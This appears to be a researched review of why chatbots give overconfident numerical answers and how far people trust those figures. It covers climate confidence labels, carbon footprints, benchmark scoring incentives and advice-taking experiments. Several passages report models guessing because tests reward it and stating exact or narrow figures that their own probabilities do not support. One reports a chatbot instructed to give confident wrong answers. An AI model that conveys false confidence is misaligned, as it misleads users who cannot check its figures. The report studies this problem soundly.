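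Giving people a glossary doesn't fix this. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* describes a study in which one group of volunteers saw only the words, another could look up the IPCC's definitions, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each term. People's estimates differed from the official meanings even when they had the definitions. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same bias towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced it. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC always print the numbers and change its definitions to fit how the public already uses the words.

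The same advice would suit a chatbot that quotes the IPCC, though these experiments tested people reading reports, not chatbots' answers. A chatbot may also use "likely" in the ordinary sense, without a set definition.

The IPCC has a second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, for how good the evidence is and how well experts agree. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested whether models could reproduce these judgments. They collected 8,094 sentences from the latest IPCC reports, removed the confidence label from each of 300 test sentences, and asked models to supply it.

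GPT-4 did best, with 47% correct after seeing four solved examples. Three volunteers without expertise in climate got 36%, and answering "medium" every time would have scored 33%. The models' most worrying weakness was with low-confidence statements. GPT-4 labelled only 5 of the 50 correctly, and on average it rated them about "medium". A user who asked about one of those claims could conclude that the science was more settled than it is.

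The same team repeated the test two years later with newer models. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without search, barely better than GPT-4 in 2023. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum. Its overconfidence also grew at first as it reasoned longer.

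With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That is probably right for questions like these, but the test makes search look unusually good. The IPCC's reports are online, with the confidence label printed directly after each sentence, so a model that finds the sentence also finds the answer. When a user asks about next summer's heat, there is no such page to find.

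### The carbon footprint of a flight, a product or a meal

A carbon footprint adds up greenhouse gases, usually in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The total depends on the system boundary, meaning which stages and effects the calculation includes. A flight's footprint may include only the carbon dioxide from the fuel, or also other effects of flying at altitude, such as the trails that aircraft leave. The British government's conversion factors allow for those effects by multiplying the carbon dioxide by 1.7. If one seat's share of the carbon dioxide were 500 kg, its footprint would be 500 kg without those effects and 850 kg with them.

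The choice of boundary can even change whether an estimate is positive or negative. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for energy from plant material that range from −56 to 163 grams per megajoule, depending on the boundary and on assumptions about soil. The lowest estimate means the fuel removes carbon from the air, while the highest means it adds a lot.

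Chatbots' estimates of the carbon footprint of manufactured goods can at least be compared with published figures. In *Eco-Amazon*, Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026) collected 159 products whose makers had declared a footprint and asked o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate it, from raw materials to disposal. The table shows some of the results in kilograms.

| Product | Declared | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
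|---|---|---|---|
| Logitech wireless mouse | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Long-sleeve T-shirt | 4.51 | 6.60 | 6.05 |
| Benchmark coffee table | 17.1 | 69.75 | 25.48 |
| Levi's 501 jeans | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| ThinkPad P1 laptop | 312 | 347.5 | 639.25 |
| Dell U2717D monitor | 541 | 232.5 | 239.32 |
| Futura Line toilet paper | 2,040 | 1,075 | 3,861.25 |

The near-perfect figures for the mouse and the jeans probably come from the makers' own published numbers. Spillo and colleagues say this doesn't matter, since a user only needs the right answer. That is fair for well-known products, but these successes are weak evidence of how a model will do on a product with no published footprint.

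On average, o3-mini was off by 48 kg for electronics, 103 kg for home and kitchen goods and 7.6 kg for clothing. The toilet paper accounts for about a fifth of the home and kitchen error. Its declared footprint of two tonnes is too large for a household pack, so the figure is probably for a tonne of paper, and the models had to guess the quantity as well as the footprint. The average error for clothing is larger than the whole footprint of either T-shirt in the published sample.

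Spillo and colleagues stress that the models were much better at ranking products than at giving exact figures. This holds for electronics, where the rank correlation was about 0.93 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. For clothing, o3-mini's was about 0.51, which the paper reports as 0.756 because it rescales the measure so that a random order scores 0.5. Rankings can also be wrong for the two products a buyer is comparing. Both models ranked the laptop's footprint above the monitor's, although the monitor's declared footprint is over 70% higher.

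Phones are an easier case, because Apple and Samsung publish a footprint for each model. In *Carbon footprint of smartphones in healthcare*, a small 2025 study of four older chatbots, ChatGPT gave exactly the manufacturer's figure for 9 of 13 phones and was never off by more than 9%. Claude put one Samsung phone at 69 kg instead of 42.8, an error of 61%. Meta AI usually gave no number and sometimes sent the user to the manufacturer's report. All four rightly gave no figure for the Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers, for which the researchers could find no published footprint either.

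Many environmental questions have no declared figure to check answers against, so Donaldson and colleagues had seventeen specialists in life-cycle assessment, the method behind most footprints, review answers from eleven general-purpose models. The specialists found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the answers. Most of the tasks were short questions about the method, so this isn't an error rate for footprints. But a model that makes mistakes about the method is less likely to choose a sensible boundary for a footprint.

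Giving a chatbot a database helps with missing facts but doesn't settle which emissions to count. *The Carbon Footprint Wizard* (Aslan, Heijungs and Ilievski, 2025) describes a chatbot that looks up ingredients in three public databases. It estimated the carbon footprint of a vegetarian pizza at 0.14 to 0.84 kg, with a midpoint of 0.49 kg. The databases cover different stages, and only one includes the indirect effects of turning land over to farming. The estimate also left out baking. In another sample answer, the chatbot put 15 minutes of baking at 0.1 to 0.2 kg, which would raise the midpoint by about 20% to 40%.

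That second answer lists 50 grams of mozzarella at 0.02 to 0.32 kg, yet gives an exact total of 0.272 kg for the whole pizza. With the base counted only once, the ingredients and baking add up to 0.29 kg even at their lowest values, and to 0.70 kg at their highest.

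## Why do models state exact figures they do not know?

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes words. In a first stage called pretraining, developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The model handles text in chunks called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At every step of a reply, it gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the reply. The model can therefore state an exact figure without looking it up or calculating it.

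Suppose a user asks how many calories are in a curry. The model might give a probability of 30% to 650, 25% to 550, 20% to 750 and the remaining 25% to other figures (these numbers are invented). The user sees only the figure that the software picks, so "650 calories" looks the same whether its probability was 30% or 99%.

Some wrong figures come from a poor method. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The task is difficult partly because models receive the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K), not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and counted one D. Models also often do long sums more accurately when they write out the steps or pass them to a program. But extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never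 learned.

### Rare facts, changed facts and missing details

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Einstein's appears on many pages, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing to prove that facts that appear only once set a minimum error rate. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. About 20% of her next catches will be species she hasn't seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh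 from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact formula subtracts some corrections. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N) / √N for N training examples, is 12 percentage points for a million examples but only 1.5 for a hundred million.

Most everyday figures follow more of a pattern than birthdays do. A model that has never seen the calorie count of one café's curry can estimate it from other curries and will probably be roughly right. Savings rates and tax thresholds are more like birthdays, because a bank or a government can choose almost any value. When one of these figures changes, the old value may appear on thousands of pages in the training data and the new one on very few, or on none if the change came after training, so the old value can still be the one the model is most likely to give.

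A question may also leave out a detail that the answer depends on. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A model can fill in the most common meaning without mentioning the gap.

Zhang and Coston (2026, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*) tested how often this happens when models write programs that predict risks from past records. One task was to predict how patients would fare without extra care. Patients who received extra care did better because of it, so a program that learns from everyone's records will make similar patients look healthier than they would be without that care. One solution is to use only records from patients who got ordinary care. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, none of the healthcare programs from six models tested in August 2026 dealt with it, and only 2% of those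 from five newer models did. In child welfare, the newer models dealt with it 23% of the time, and in another 57% of their replies the explanation mentioned the problem but the program didn't solve it.

When the prompt specified what to predict, what to assume and how to do the calculation, 99% to 100% of the models' programs were right. The tasks were specialist work for analysts, and the newer models got the employment task right 78% of the time without a hint. But the failures resemble those in everyday questions about tax or steps, where a model calculates correctly for a situation that isn't the user's.

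### Different answers to the same question

The software usually picks the next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If three figures have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

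In principle, the same question should then always get the same answer. In practice, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) explains that this also depends on the hardware, the numerical software and how the company groups requests for processing. These can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and the order affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference that small can decide which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice. This may partly explain why carbohydrate estimates for one photograph of paella varied so much at the lowest setting.

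A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but not more accurate. For the curry, the software would give 650 every time, even though the model had assigned a combined probability of 70% to other figures. When answers vary, as with the three different birthdays, anyone who asks more than once can at least see that something is wrong.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make its answers more accurate, but this can make its confidence less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after further training that rewarded some answers over others. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' continued guessing to how developers mark tests.

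Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues looked at gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Many tests of everyday figures have the same fault. The 2024 percentile test required a single number, and Hobor and colleagues counted a request for clarification as an invalid reply.

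Kalai and colleagues propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before answering. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
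|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. A model that always declined would score zero and beat both. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so it still guessed far too often for that penalty.

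The algebra proves that guessing raises scores, but not how much of models' guessing comes from that incentive. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls his research with Kalai "entirely theoretical". People's preferences probably contribute too, because companies train models on people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on such ratings would learn to sound sure even if every test penalised errors. GPT-4's loss of calibration is consistent with both explanations.

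Simply telling a model about the penalty doesn't work well either, at least with older models. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024 difficult science questions with no reward for a right answer and a one-point penalty for a wrong one. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the questions were replaced with a pure gamble, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could judge whether a bet was worth taking, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question. Splitting the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised scores when errors were heavily penalized.

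Researchers disagree about whether invented answers are inevitable because they define errors differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will invent answers to some inputs. The proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a failure. Kalai and colleagues, who don't count an admission of ignorance as an error, reply that it is easy to build a system that answers only from a database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Their definition is more useful for someone asking about a pension rule.

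### Ranges that are too narrow

A model asked how many calories are in a curry can usually give a useful range, such as 500 to 900, so "I don't know" is a poor answer. Statisticians have a way of scoring ranges that also discourages false confidence. For a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. If the curry has 750 calories, a range of 600 to 700 scores 100 + 20 × 50, or 1,100, while 500 to 900 scores 400. If it has 650, the narrow range scores 100 and the wide one still scores 400. A narrow range therefore scores better on average only if it usually contains the true value.

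*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models for overprecision by asking them for ranges on nearly 7,000 questions with numerical answers. The table shows how often the models' 90% ranges contained the right answer.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 5.5% | 19.0% | 20.3% |
| Medicine | 47.7% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
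| General knowledge | 58.7% | 68.2% | 80.1% |

The finance results look worse than they are. Those questions are about particular companies' financial reports, but the published prompt doesn't include the report. Few people could answer them without it either. Well-calibrated ranges would still contain the answer 90% of the time, but they might have to stretch from thousands to billions of dollars.

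Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the correct answer. On the medical questions, GPT-4o mini's 60% and 95% ranges both contained it about 60% of the time, so the 60% ranges were well calibrated only by accident. The ranges did tend to be wider where the model knew less, so their width gives some indication of how much the model knows, even though the stated percentage doesn't.

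*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The researchers scored answers only to the nearest power of ten. Even so, when three small commercial models gave ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time, the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time.

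They suggest that a model behaves as if it could see only part of the range of possible answers each time, with the extremes cut off. If it sees a random part holding 65% of the probability, even a range covering that whole part will contain the truth only about 65% of the time. The theory fits their results, though they haven't shown that models work this way internally. It also fits a result from Bahaj and colleagues, who merged nine of GPT-4o mini's ranges for each medical question into one range covering them all. The merged ranges contained the answer 82% of the time, so the variation between answers reflected uncertainty that a single answer left out.

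A model's token probabilities reflect more of its uncertainty than its written answers do. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write 90% ranges, 63% of them contained the truth. When they built the ranges from the model's probabilities for possible answers, 85% did. The written ranges were therefore much more confident than the model's own probabilities justified.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In the April 2026 test by Hobor and colleagues, at most 44% of the models' 95% ranges contained the true value. More reasoning made the ranges wider but not significantly more likely to contain the true value. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' ranges for how well computer algorithms would perform. The true value fell within 15.4% of GPT-5's ranges and 13.0% of Gemini 3's, compared with 36.5% of ranges chosen at random. The models' ranges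 were 8 to 27 times as wide as the real uncertainty in the results, so they must often have been in the wrong place. These questions are harder and more specialised than those in the 2025 tests, so the lower percentages don't show that models have got worse.

### Why the same models can prove theorems

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that models which fail at simple tasks have also made remarkable progress in mathematics. AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The paper also cites a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean.

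A mathematical problem normally states everything needed to solve it, and a program such as Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so failed attempts waste only computing time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which Lean can identify. If a model makes 500 estimates of the calories in a curry, one may be exactly right, but no program can identify which one. Averaging the estimates reduces random variation, but it doesn't help if most of them are too low because the model missed the oil.

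Kelly and colleagues measured how far the best result can differ from the usual one, using 544 questions that people find easy. The questions, some with pictures, come in families of four closely related versions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and they got at least one right answer in every family. But when they had to answer every related version correctly on every try, their average score fell to 85.8%.

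That is about what occasional, scattered mistakes would produce. At 97% accuracy, four independent answers are all correct 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. At the same accuracy, someone who asks about three meals a day for a month would have a 6% chance of getting all 90 answers right. Real questions about meals will have a different error rate, partly because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which a failure would be surprising. Their results are still relevant to food photographs, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

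### Is language the wrong basis for numbers?

Vandeventer and colleagues argue that larger language models won't fix these problems because a description contains less information than the data it describes. An insurer's records may show exactly how its losses grew, but the sentence "losses were worse than expected" omits the figures. A model trained only on that sentence can't recover them, however large it is.

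They put this into a formula. Suppose a question has m possible answers, and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least

(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

With 1,025 possible answers and 6 bits of uncertainty, the error rate is at least 5/10, or 50%. The real rate can be much higher. If the 6 bits come from 64 equally likely answers, a guess is right only once in 64 times. The formula for this minimum doesn't depend on the model's size or how much it reasons.

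The same loss explains why three curves with the same mean and standard deviation gave three different percentiles for one household income. We could find the right percentile from the full list of incomes, but not by improving the arithmetic.

Vandeventer and colleagues also object that sampled answers can change from one attempt to the next, and that nobody can trace a figure from a model's memory back to the records behind it. They argue that a model's stated confidence is based on what it learned about how people express confidence, not about how often they are right. They propose models trained directly on numerical records, with a language model used only to interpret the question and explain the result. The three researchers work for Duo Dimensio, which develops such systems. Their main evidence is a computer-security system that they acknowledge doesn't meet their full definition.

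The paper's argument about lost information is correct, but it applies to fewer everyday questions than the title suggests, because text includes tables and official figures as well as vague descriptions. For example, a government page that states the ISA allowance preserves the exact number. The paper's claim about confidence is also too strong if it means that language models have no useful measure of uncertainty, because GPT-4o mini's token probabilities gave much better ranges than its written answers.

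Search and code already supply much of what Vandeventer and colleagues say is missing. A search can find the official figure and a program can do the calculation. In one case, supplying the share price turned wildly wrong answers into exact ones. Vandeventer and colleagues call tools the strongest objection to their position, but they also say that tools support it, because the database and the calculator then do the numerical work. They add that a program written by a language model is only as reliable as the model's choice of what to calculate, and the risk-prediction programs that Zhang and Coston tested support this warning. For most everyday questions, though, a good official source and a calculator would be enough, without a new kind of model.

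Tools can't recover information that nobody has given or measured. A program can multiply 30 grams of oil by its calories per gram, but only if the cook has provided the amount. A search can find step counts for women in their sixties, but the model can't match them to a user who hasn't given her age and sex. No source can show what investments will return next year or whether a particular person will have a heart attack. The best answer to those questions is a range or a probability, and a model with tools can still make the range too narrow.

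Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing reliable, a test that gives no credit for "I couldn't find it" still rewards a model for guessing a plausible number.

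## Do people believe a chatbot's numbers, and can they tell when one is wrong?

People usually accept what a chatbot tells them, and in experiments they accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. But few of those experiments used calorie counts, pension limits or temperatures. The most direct evidence on figures comes from a test about cars. Much of the rest comes from trivia, puzzles and older research on advice from other people or simple algorithms.

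### How far do people move?

Psychologists measure the influence of a number by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and asking again. Weight on advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the whole distance:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a lunch has 500 calories, a chatbot estimates 700, and the person settles on 590. The person has moved 90 calories across a 200-calorie gap, so the weight on advice is 90 / 200, or 0.45. It would be 0 if the person had ignored the chatbot and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

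Averages of this measure can mislead. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone moves a bit less than halfway towards the advice, or that 45 people in 100 adopt it and the other 55 ignore it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, a 2021 analysis of people's responses to advice, only about a third to a half of responses changed at all. The measure can also produce extreme values when the first guess is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 695, sees 700 and changes to 680 has a weight of −3, so researchers usually limit values to between 0 and 1.

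The best-known study of numerical advice from algorithms, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), predates chatbots. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from participants. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%).

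A more recent experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), found no such preference. People making numerical forecasts gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. This may differ from the earlier result because people give more weight to an expert than to a group of strangers. The weights also depend on how they are calculated. A method that gave more influence to forecasts far from the advice put the human expert's weight at 0.55.

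How far people should move depends on who is more accurate. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight on advice is

a² / (a² + b²)

where a is the typical size of the person's errors and b the typical size of the adviser's. Two equally good estimates deserve equal weight, or 0.5. If the person's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. By this standard, the people guessing weights moved too little. Someone who started at 144 pounds and moved 45% of the way to 163 would end at about 153, still 11 pounds too low.

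Giving advice a lot of weight is a problem when people give bad advice as much weight as good advice. A high weight alone doesn't show that they are gullible.

What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person. They judged the models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But the two groups' final donation decisions did not differ from each other, or from those of people who got no advice. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, which makes the comparison a little less clear. Still, a survey of whether people say they trust chatbots doesn't measure how many would act on a chatbot's figure.

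### A wrong figure about a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested a decision that depended on specific figures. They asked 90 people in the US to imagine running a delivery service and to choose one SUV from each of several pairs. The better SUV had more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) for its length. Some participants used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, and others used an ordinary search engine.

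On the first four pairs, people using the AI tool chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for those using ordinary search, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI users were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4.

The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers picked because the tool often got its cargo space wrong. It tended to give the space with the seats up, which was a real measurement of the right car but not the one the task called for. For this pair, 47% of the AI users chose the better vehicle, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

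Of the 51 AI users, 27 received a wrong answer and all of them chose the wrong car, while the 24 who received accurate answers all chose the right one. Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched again to check it. The two groups differed mostly in how they had worded their searches. Most of those who made a single search and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while the 11 people who made four or more searches all got accurate figures.

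Afterwards, the AI users and the search engine users rated their results equally reliable. The AI users enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the other group.

The experiment shows that people had little protection once the figure was wrong, but the 47% doesn't measure how often AI search misleads people. The researchers chose the car in order to produce an error, and the model dates from early 2023. The tool also lacked the links that many current ones provide, which some participants complained about.

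In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without any colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% when the more probable figures were also coloured green. The colours helped by prompting people to search again. Among those who saw no colours, 19 people asked for the full comparison on both an easy pair and the difficult one. All 19 were right on the easy pair and wrong on the difficult one, and only two made a useful follow-up search on either.

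The researchers had arranged for later searches to return correct figures, which made the warning colours more likely to help. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw a warning colour system chose the wrong car.

### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People who read a chatbot's answer without checking it can judge it only by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people can tell from that wording. In its experiments, 301 people in the US read models' answers with short explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were exam-style multiple choice and trivia, so most were not about numbers.

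The researchers compared people's judgments with the models' own token probabilities. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right answer a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

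People also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right overall. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would overestimate its score on such a test. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

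Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A reply that adds a paragraph about ingredients to a calorie figure may therefore seem more reliable than the figure alone, even if the paragraph adds no evidence. Plain statements of doubt such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably, but models don't normally include them, as UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, points out.

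Participants chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. So telling people to be more sceptical won't help much if they know no more than the model and have no way to check its answers.

Newer evidence supports this. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested ways to label chatbots' answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one only about 55% of the time.

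People often don't check even simple sums, although mathematical answers should be the easiest to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

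Participants could consult a chatbot, but they didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give right answers to some questions and what Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as confident-sounding wrong answers to others. In the first study, people without the chatbot got about 46% of questions right. With access to it, they got 71% right when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If they had been able to spot the errors, they would have followed almost none of the wrong answers.

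Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer instead of working one out. Relying on the chatbot often helped. Access to it raised scores by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong, so it would have raised the average score if it had been right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would have raised the average from 46% to 67%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for insulin doses.

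Access to a chatbot also makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

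In the third experiment, access to AI raised participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying participants 10 cents for a right answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and 17% of their answers were right, about half the score of people with the same incentive but no AI.

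In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do at the top of search results. When no payment was at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without the AI. The researchers built the experiments around wrong answers, and three better-known models often got the same questions right, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence about chatbots in general. The fall in "I don't know" responses is more relevant to everyday figures, because people who know they don't know this year's pension limit have a reason to look it up, and an instant answer removes that reason.

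### Do exact figures sound more reliable?

An exact number like "687 calories" sounds like a measurement, while a rounded one like "about 700" sounds like a guess. Psychologists have studied this difference for years, mostly using advice given by people rather than chatbots.

In an experiment by Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues, volunteers judged the confidence of people who had supposedly answered geography questions. The volunteers thought someone who gave a distance as 20.85 miles was more confident than someone who said 21, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In a second experiment, modelled on a game show about prices, volunteers preferred suggested prices such as $63 to round ones such as $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* applied the finding to financial advisers, who may seem more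 reliable if they quote a return of 6.4% instead of 6%.

Exact figures also affect people's own estimates. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) reports a study of 195 people, who tended to follow advice more when it was more precise and also thought such advice was better. There was no sign that very precise advice backfired. In five studies reported in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), people adjusted a given starting number less when it was exact than when it was round.

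This habit makes sense in ordinary conversation, because people tend to use finer units when they are sure, so an exact figure from a person often reflects knowledge. But a language model can write "687" as easily as "700", regardless of what it has learned about the meal. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns of the same problem with probabilities. People hear a 65% chance of rain as approximate, because 65 is a multiple of five, but 52% implies a precision that a machine may not have.

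One important study provides evidence on the other side. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) asked 112 people to guess what shops had paid for a DVD drive. Half read the retail price as given by a retailer, and half read an average price that a computer program had supposedly calculated. The table shows how far their guesses fell below the retail price.

| Source of the price | Price of $30 | Price of $29.75 |
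|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

The exact price pulled people's guesses closer when it came from a retailer, but not when it came from a program. Zhang and Schwarz explain that we expect a person, but not a program, to choose a level of detail for a reason. If people think of chatbots as calculators, the extra digits in "687" may not make the figure more persuasive.

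It is unclear whether that result applies to chatbots, since none of these precision experiments used one. The 2013 program displayed a single line of text, while a chatbot writes in full sentences and answers follow-up questions, so people may treat a chatbot more like the retailer. The 2013 experiment was also small, with about 28 people for each version.

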